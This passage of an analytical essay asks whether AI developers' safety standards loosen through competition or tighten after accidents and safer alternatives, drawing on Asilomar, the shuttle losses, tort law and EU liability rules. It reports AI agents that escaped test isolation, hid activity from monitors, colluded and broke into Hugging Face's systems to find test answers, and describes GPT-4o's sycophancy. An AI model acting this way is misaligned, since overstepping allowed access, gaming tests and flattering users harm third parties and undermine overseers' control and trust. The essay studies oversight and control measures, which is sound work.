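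Competitive events are so common that timing alone shows little. Suppose that rivals make two important moves a month at random. The chance of at least one in the month before any given revision is

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86

So 86 per cent of revisions would follow a rival's move even if competition had no influence. If competition did cause a revision, a rival's move would certainly have come first, so seeing one before a revision favours drift by only about 1.2 to 1. If important safety findings arrive once every two months, 39 per cent of revisions would follow one by chance, and seeing one before a revision favours learning by about 2.5 to 1. The rarer kind of event is therefore stronger evidence. These rates are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones.

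The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy shows why the test should be applied to each commitment separately. Previously, an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive without human help automatically triggered stricter safeguards. After the revision, it triggered further tests instead. Anthropic said it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3 protection. It also began testing models less often, because a three-month schedule had left staff too little time to improve their methods. Both changes look like learning, although Anthropic's list of changes gives its conclusions without the evidence for them. But the revision also softened the commitment to pause, without explanation, and added an exception for competitors.

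On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. It justified the change on grounds of risk, arguing that criminals were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. It cited no new finding or competitive event. That same month, it put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time. Karnofsky recalls that some staff had thought the standard required protection against such insiders, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. The company's own deadline may therefore explain the change better than a new finding or competitive event.

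Version 3.0 followed both kinds of event. Anthropic had new but ambiguous evidence from biological tests, and Kaplan cited competitors. Enterprise AI World's headline also linked the change to threats from the US Department of Defense, though Anthropic's announcement did not mention them. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025, so events in early 2026 could have influenced only its final form or timing. Applying the test requires knowing when people inside the company decided, and outsiders see only the publication date.

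Evidence for the test's other predictions is mixed. Exceptions for competitors have spread, as expected under drift. Changes to thresholds are harder to interpret. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on how often a model may lie in a test with a general standard of acceptable risk, and published no explanation. A company might remove a number because the test was poor or because its models kept coming close to the limit. Learning may also lead a developer to "qualify" a threshold, so the prediction about thresholds can't distinguish learning from drift.

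Judging by the reasons its staff gave, Anthropic loosened its pause commitment more because of competition than because of any safety finding. Nobody outside the companies can tell why most of the other 200 or so commitments were loosened. To find out, researchers would need dated drafts and the evidence behind each change. They could also check whether a developer that loosened a safeguard because of a rival restores it once the rival becomes more careful. If it doesn't, the original reason can't explain why the safeguard stays loose.

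### Gene splicing after Asilomar

Biologists have relaxed strict safety rules after gathering evidence for doing so. In 1974, Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited some experiments.

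Researchers then studied whether the feared accident could happen. Most experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. K-12 died out within days when volunteers swallowed it. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that inserting foreign genes would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. Scientists at the NIH put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

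An NIH advisory committee reviewed the evidence, and the agency held public hearings before relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978. Around the same time, the government added more members from outside the field to the committee. By the early 1980s, most experiments required little special containment.

Critics dispute how far the evidence justified this. In the mouse studies, some preparations of the combined DNA caused infection when injected. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that scientists had used the Falmouth conclusion, which concerned epidemics, to suggest that the work was safe in general, including for laboratory staff. She also stressed the pressures of the time, when Congress was considering legislation that many biologists opposed, new companies hoped to sell products made by gene splicing, and American laboratories feared losing ground to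 foreign ones. The NIH was both writing the rules and funding the research. Others objected that the Asilomar meeting had left out biological weapons and given the public little say.

The timing test would therefore be inconclusive here too, since safety findings and competitive pressure arrived together. The case for learning depends on the content of the evidence. Researchers had tested the specific danger that the rules addressed and published results that critics could use against them. The strain also stayed much the same between experiments, so findings from 1977 still applied in 1980.

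AI developers rarely have that advantage. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI models help people with biological work, but noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. While the results remained ambiguous, it kept its protections against biological weapons, much as the biologists kept theirs until they had tested the bacteria.

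## Do release norms tighten after an accident?

NASA became stricter after it lost *Challenger* in 1986. It grounded its remaining shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the booster joint whose seals had failed and set up a new safety office. The redesigned joint never caused an accident. But in 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and another seven astronauts to a hazard it had known about since before *Challenger*.

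### Foam strikes and the loss of *Columbia*

Insulating foam broke off the space shuttle's external fuel tank, even though NASA had originally specified that the tank must not shed debris that could hit the shuttle. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable photographs. Because the shuttles kept returning safely and technicians repaired their heat shields, NASA came to regard foam loss as a maintenance problem.

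Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, told the *Challenger* investigators that large pieces of insulation had come off a series of four or five tanks, and that NASA had put a camera on a later flight and confirmed that the insulation was damaging the shuttle. He offered this as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the fuel tank hit one of the space shuttle's boosters. Managers ordered a study of the cause, but did not classify the strike as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required them to deal with it formally before the next launch. They launched two more shuttles before the study was finished. The second was *Columbia*, and foam from the same part of the tank knocked a hole in the heat shield on its left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue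 the request. During re-entry, hot gas entered the hole and the shuttle broke up.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA tolerated foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank without enough engineering justification. Safety staff, who should have challenged this, did not speak up.

### Why NASA's caution faded

NASA's repair of the joint lasted because it changed the hardware, so nobody had to remember or defend it. Caution about other hazards depended on people staying worried. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected NASA to be scrupulous at first after this second accident too, but warned that the energy would "inevitably dissipate over time", as it does in many large organisations.

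Pressure to save money and time had also returned. The shuttle workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. By then managers were working towards a date for delivering Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this deadline artificial. Declaring a formal anomaly in October could have put the date at risk, and the safety office created after *Challenger* lacked the authority to insist on one.

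The Board therefore tried to ensure that the next tightening would last. Graham Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that it made 29 recommendations, and that NASA had to carry out 15 of them before flying again. The others were for the longer term, because the Board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It wanted an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

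On the first flight after the *Columbia* accident, in July 2005, another large piece of foam broke off but missed the shuttle. NASA grounded the fleet again for almost a year. Before 2003, it had usually treated a near miss like this as a success. NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after the accident without losing another shuttle, but that is too few to prove much. It retired the fleet in 2011, so nobody knows whether this second round of caution would have faded as well.

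### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, without some of the safeguards it applies for customers. It intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round both restrictions, shared what they found and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. They obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents identified the attack as wrong and refused to take part. The attack didn't help the others, because most already had answers that OpenAI's marking system would have accepted.

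Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. Security staff rebuilt it, and the tests resumed. Those leading the repair did not know how significant the message board was, and their lack of knowledge resembles the structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA.

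OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight. But the company was already monitoring many training runs before July, though not the tests in question.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. After a wider review of its own, OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

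The months before July had seemed uneventful partly because nobody was looking. Once the companies looked, they had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk (R), so at least the first part of their response counts as learning.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first response to the break-in. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI was responding both to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

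OpenAI also introduced rules that outlasted the pause. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the work. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power an activity needs, so a rival that skipped it could run about 20 per cent more work on the same hardware.

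OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra, with safeguards for its Critical rating, about six weeks after disclosing the break-in. Then, on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

This second failure suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, but the response to it is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's standards had risen. In May, staff noticed forbidden internet access and work continued. In September, OpenAI stopped its most important training after a similar event, even though it said it had contained the incident.

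Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments, and it repaired the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new environments that work offline. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company concluded that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This fairly modest conclusion doesn't rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect.

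In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This decision is more directly relevant to release norms than the training pauses are, because OpenAI held back a planned product. In November, however, it released GPT-6 Cyber, another Critical model, to a small group of vetted customers.

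OpenAI said in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but it does not appear to have published a finished version by late November. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, instead describes a new process that requires staff to make a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, as training proceeds. If OpenAI enforces this, inconclusive evidence should count against continuing. NASA had reversed that burden of proof before *Challenger*. OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully follow it.

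### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's accidents happened in an outside tester's environment that had internet access by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

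The outside tests resumed on new conditions. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, testers should keep the model offline and confirm this before every test, state what it may and may not do, and monitor it as it works. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no warning of such serious misbehaviour from its pre-release checks, and added a test that gives the model a task it cannot solve by permitted means.

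Some of Anthropic's tightening came before any known accident. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month after finding that it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them and reinstated those only after repairs. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work, and set conditions they had to meet before returning. So a company can become stricter before an accident, but this effort largely overlooked tests by outsiders, where the accidents happened.

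### Outside evaluators

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

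Inside access would help with failures like the one in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, whereas the July incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it has been preparing to do this work, but the incident's timing supports it.

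Earlier outside reviews had been narrow. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate the July incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed warnings of May and June.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to try out closer access for external evaluators. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could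 remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any cuts.

By mid-October, METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo, for example, has a team of six for four months, and it cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI may not ask Apollo to cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts limit its conclusions, which makes these terms better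 than those of the summer trial.

Gyges (2026) argues against the whole arrangement in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, on the grounds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The comparison with NASA supports part of this objection. The *Columbia* investigators wanted an independent authority that could refuse a waiver, whereas Amodei's pledge lets evaluators inspect and report but not stop a release. An unfavourable public report could still put pressure on a company if the evaluators can get the evidence.

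Staff may also become reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

### Who can reverse the changes?

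| Measure | Type | Who can reverse it | Did a competitor match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Pause, now over | OpenAI | Partly, by Anthropic's pause in riskier training |
| OpenAI's 11-day halt in September | Pause, now over | OpenAI | No known equivalent at Anthropic |
| OpenAI's monitoring and offline training | Company rules with no end date | OpenAI | Partly, by Anthropic's own monitoring and isolation |
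| Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests | Pause, now over | Anthropic | Partly, by OpenAI's halt to some of its own tests |
| Anthropic's conditions for outside testers | Company rule | Anthropic | No known equivalent at OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision about one product | OpenAI | Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November |
| Access for outside evaluators | Voluntary pledge, then agreements | Each company, subject to any contract | Yes, but on narrower terms at OpenAI |
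| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | Each signatory | Yes, by other large American companies |

None of these measures is legally required. Laws such as California's require developers to publish changes to their safety policies, but that requirement predates the accidents and doesn't oblige a company to keep any particular safeguard. A company could drop its monitoring to free a sixth of its computing power, though it might have to explain why.

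Anthropic distinguishes between a company slowing down alone and an industry slowing down together, and it wants a lawful, verifiable way to do the second. Most of the measures in the table are steps a company took alone, which are easier to oppose on the grounds that rivals are going ahead anyway.

### A lasting change or a brief one?

On one reading, AI developers' standards respond to harm much as they should. Both companies gave up weeks of training after accidents that did limited damage, and OpenAI reacted more strongly to a small event in September than it had to the first signs in May. Ending a pause isn't by itself evidence that standards have loosened, because a company that stops to repair a fault should restart once the repair is done. Several of the new rules are also still in force.

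On the other reading, the companies tightened their release norms briefly and are already loosening them. OpenAI released a Critical model six weeks after disclosing the break-in, and had to stop training again less than three weeks after that. It weakened its promise on evaluators in about two months. It also decided for itself when its repairs were good enough to resume.

The first reading fits the months up to November better, but under either one, companies would be strict soon after an accident. NASA was also strict when it resumed flights in 1988, and it lost *Columbia* more than fourteen years later. Outsiders could tell the two readings apart only if the companies published how much of their training and testing they monitor, how many exceptions they grant, and how often staff dismiss alerts that later prove correct. Anthropic has already found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed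 accurate warnings about training environments as false alarms. Cutting monitoring because a cheaper system caught just as many staged break-out attempts would be learning, but cutting it because a year had passed without an incident would probably be drift.

The companies have also tightened their rules most in testing and training, where they had just failed. The new rules do much less about dangers that have not yet caused a comparable accident, such as criminals using an open-weight model that its developer can no longer withdraw. NASA similarly repaired the shuttle's booster joint after the Challenger accident but kept flying with foam that came loose.

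## Do standards rise when a safer alternative becomes available?

Standards can also rise without an accident. If a company offers a chatbot that does the same work as rival chatbots but causes half the harm, people may stop accepting the rivals, even though they are no more dangerous than before.

### The safest system as the baseline

A critic who rejects a model because something safer exists reasons much like a developer who defends one because a rival's is worse. Both subtract a baseline from the model's estimated risk and check whether the difference is within their tolerance. The developer takes the baseline from the riskiest system available, as in a competitor clause, while the critic uses the harm that would occur if everyone instead used the safest system that offers similar benefits.

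Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equally useful chatbots give 50, 30 and 10 dangerous replies per million conversations with people in distress. A company wants to release a fourth that would give 35, and the tolerance is 5. Compared with the riskiest chatbot, R − B is 35 − 50 = −15, so the company may release it, but compared with the safest, R − B is 35 − 10 = 25, so the company must hold it back.

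The highest risk that either rule allows is the baseline plus 5. The table shows how these limits change as companies release more chatbots.

| Chatbots available (dangerous replies per million) | Limit with the riskiest as baseline | Limit with the safest as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10 | 55 | 15 |
| 50, 30, 10, 4 | 55 | 9 |
| 55, 50, 30, 10, 4 | 60 | 9 |

A new release can only raise the first limit and only lower the second. In the second row, even the chatbot that used to set the standard fails, because its 10 dangerous replies exceed the new limit of 9. The strict limit can rise again only if the safest product disappears. If its maker closed down, for example, the limit would return to 15.

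A safer system sets a fair standard for others only if it offers similar benefits. Judged on safety alone, a chatbot that refused to talk to anyone in distress would make every other chatbot look unacceptable, because it would never give those people a dangerous reply. When the safer system is much less useful, people have to weigh the lost benefit against the harm avoided.

A strict baseline also raises the question of what to do about products already on sale. Two of the three original chatbots exceed the limit of 15, although they may have met every standard when they were released.

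### A tugboat without a radio

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia. They passed the harbour at Delaware Breakwater around midnight in good weather. A gale struck the next day, and two of the barges later sank. Four other tugs had taken shelter in the harbour, and three of their captains testified that they had received weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper*'s captain had a radio that usually didn't work, and the *Montrose*'s captain had an unreliable home-made one.

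In *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931) held at trial that the tugs' owner should have supplied working radios because tugs on that coast almost universally used them. One captain put the figure at 90 per cent. Hand (1932) reached the same result on appeal in *The Tj Hooper*, but for a different reason. He found no general custom, but he did not think the owner could rely on its absence, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and warned of dangers that a crew could not learn about any other way.

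*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the case to AI, arguing that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not merely by common practice, so voluntary safety standards may carry legal weight even where no statute requires them. The paper also describes the lack of a radio as common practice in 1928, which Coxe would have disputed. The two judges differed partly because Coxe counted radios that captains had bought themselves, while Hand considered what the owners supplied and found that only one company supplied them. If most tugs did carry a radio, the courts were punishing a company that had fallen behind common practice, and the case is weaker evidence that judges can raise standards across a whole industry.

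An AI developer could face a similar claim if it skipped the kind of monitoring that OpenAI now uses in training and tests. If its agents broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could argue that the developer should have used an available safeguard. The developer might reply that the 20 per cent more computing power monitoring needs is a large expense, and that nobody has shown monitoring to be as dependable as a radio.

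### Alternative designs and French trains

In product liability cases, American courts can compare a product with a design that no company has sold. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person usually has to show that the alternative was practical when the company sold the product. Courts in some states do not require this and instead ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

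If a chatbot encourages a user to starve herself, her lawyers could propose a version that passes such conversations to a more careful model. They would have to show that this version would have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost, without making the chatbot much less useful to everyone else. This comparison effectively makes the safest practical design the baseline, so an industry can't protect itself by declining to build a safeguard.

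French railways follow a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues quote a description of it that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. "Globally" refers to the overall risk, so a new train could have slightly riskier doors if better brakes more than made up for them. The principle keeps the standard from falling, but it does not require anyone to build a safer train. It raises the standard only after someone chooses to build one, because later trains then have to match it.

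### Rules that protect older products

GAMAB applies when an operator introduces a system, so trains already in service can keep running. Many safety laws have a similar exemption for older products. The American Clean Air Act, for example, set strict limits for new power plants but exempted many existing ones unless their owners substantially modified them. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules for them begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

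These exemptions protect people who followed the rules of their time and spare them the cost of replacing equipment that still works. They can also slow the improvement the new rule was meant to bring. If new power plants need expensive filters and old ones don't, owners of old plants have a reason to keep them running longer.

Europe's new law on compensation for defective products also limits comparisons with better products. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which expressly covers software, a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one exists, whether the better product came out before or after the one that caused the harm. The equivalent clause in the previous directive, from 1985, mentioned only better products that came later.

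The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original wording, under which the new directive applied to products that companies placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The old directive covers products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product that came out on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

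The words "sole reason" still allow a safer product to count as part of a larger case. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and safer products on the market could affect what people may reasonably expect. A user harmed by a chatbot could cite safer products along with other evidence, such as how foreseeable her use was.

The directive is also stricter about software that a manufacturer still controls. Courts normally consider when a product came onto the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of it, they consider when it left that control. A company may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers still controls it, so the developer probably can't defend itself by showing that the chatbot met the standards of its launch year.

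### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and many ChatGPT users came to like its warm, conversational style. It also tended to be sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them even when they were wrong. This can be dangerous if, for example, a user believes that strangers are following her and the chatbot confirms it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected strongly, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal’, sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users did not get it back.

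Some of these users did not consider the new model a substitute. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports on research by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the time of the first removal. More than a third of the users described GPT-4o as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users are, but their reaction shows why it can be hard to establish that a safer model offers similar benefits. A safety expert may see a model that disagrees more as an improvement with no drawback, while someone who valued the old model's agreeableness sees the loss of the feature she was paying for.

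Adults should arguably be free to choose a riskier chatbot, since most of the danger is to themselves. This argument is weaker for users in a mental health crisis, who may be least able to judge whether the chatbot is harming them.

### Was GPT-5 safer?

OpenAI already knew that it could misjudge sycophancy, because in spring 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Training on users' approval probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

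OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* named one version of GPT-5 as GPT-4o's successor and claimed significant progress in reducing sycophancy. According to the passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. Training on the score is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the same score less convincing as evidence of success, because a model can learn to do well on the scored conversations and still flatter users in others.

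The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful responses than GPT-4o, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The group blamed safe completion, a new method in which the model tries to give a safe partial answer where it might once have refused. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that the difference was greatest for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

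OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes how more than 170 mental health experts helped with the update, which the company estimated had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives two further comparisons:

- Experts who reviewed 677 responses to difficult mental health conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.
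- In an automated test with more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.

The two tests used different judges, so they can't be combined to show how the original GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o. But in the second test, the original GPT-5, which OpenAI offered as a replacement in August, fell short in 73 per cent of the deliberately hard cases. Users who demanded GPT-4o back at that point were not clearly asking for a more dangerous product.

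By late October, OpenAI had better evidence that it could offer something safer, although it had produced that evidence itself. The updated model still had problems, and even the safest available system may not be safe enough. A 39 per cent reduction in undesired responses would leave 61 for every 100 that GPT-4o gave. In November, the OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) reported psychologists' warning that GPT-5 failed to challenge harmful statements.

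### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

If OpenAI had followed the upward comparison strictly, it would have withdrawn GPT-4o soon after its experts judged the updated GPT-5 to be safer. It kept GPT-4o for more than three months, but it reduced the danger by switching some sensitive conversations to a more careful model, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creativity that users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason, and it promised to make ChatGPT less cautious and less "preachy". It retired GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT on the same day, which also makes the decision look routine.

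The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because free users could not choose it. If 5 per cent of users paid for ChatGPT (an invented figure), 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. A petition to save the model gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

Legal pressure may have contributed to GPT-4o's retirement. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned the model. A plaintiff could use OpenAI's own comparison to help show that a safer design existed, at least for harm that GPT-4o caused after October 2025. This gives developers a reason to retire old models promptly, but also a reason not to publish comparisons that make them look bad.

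OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o gradually. Business and education customers could keep it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still build products with it through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The last two text versions will remain there until 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns. OpenAI would hardly have left GPT-4o there for so long if it had considered the model unacceptable in itself. But the critics in National Herald thought the API version lacked the conversational depth of the one they had used, so OpenAI may have first removed the version that encouraged the most attachment.

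OpenAI announced the final shutdown of GPT-4o only three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. This is weak evidence of a safety concern about GPT-4o in particular, because OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 the same short notice on the same day.

A model's retirement does not show that standards have risen, because companies also retire models that cost too much to run. Strong objections to a new chatbot as sycophantic as GPT-4o would be better evidence. Such objections seem likely after the lawsuits and the withdrawn update, and OpenAI now measures sycophancy in its models. The standard for new chatbots may therefore have risen even if OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o for safety reasons.

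### Models that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own servers. Some of the model's supporters want to end that control. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models. The supporter who wrote the proposal argues that OpenAI treats GPT-4o as too old to offer but too valuable to release. He asks only for the finished model, not the training data or methods, and OpenAI would not have to keep running it.

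This would keep users from losing a companion whenever a company changes its products. But OpenAI could no longer switch a user in crisis to a safer model, or withdraw GPT-4o if new evidence showed it was more harmful than anyone had thought.

A safer open-weight model may replace an older one for most people and still leave the worst harms unchanged. Suppose 5,000 people use an old model, 20 of them to commit fraud. A new model is just as useful for honest work but refuses to help with fraud. Even if all 4,980 honest users switch, the 20 fraudsters will keep the old model because it still helps them. If the old model had been hosted, the developer could have moved everyone to the new one at once.

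The law can still influence companies that distribute or build on old open-weight models, but it can't control every private copy. The European Union's new product liability directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to promote its business may still be liable, because the directive also covers products that businesses supply for free.

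### Bengio's Scientist AI

A safer alternative could also be a different kind of system. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed one with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Most leading developers are building agents, but Bengio's "Scientist AI" would be designed to understand the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no goals of its own, so in principle it would have no reason to deceive people or resist a shutdown.

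If such a system worked, it could replace agents for some purposes, such as forecasting the effects of a drug. It could not directly replace an agent that books flights or repairs software, because customers pay for those actions. Someone could connect it to tools and repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal, but this would bring back much of the danger the system was meant to avoid.

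Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. This guardrail would resemble the radio in the tugboat case, because a company could add it to an existing product. A court or regulator would then need to know how many harmful actions it stops, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how much it costs.

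Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI is as useful as leading systems, or that it is safer at a comparable level of ability. Critics can use the proposal to argue for more research into non-agentic AI, but it does not yet make releasing an ordinary agent unreasonable.

### Conditions for a rise

A standard is likely to rise when the safer alternative offers comparable benefits at a bearable cost, its safety advantage is measurable, someone can withdraw the old system, and someone can insist on the change. The table applies these conditions to four cases.

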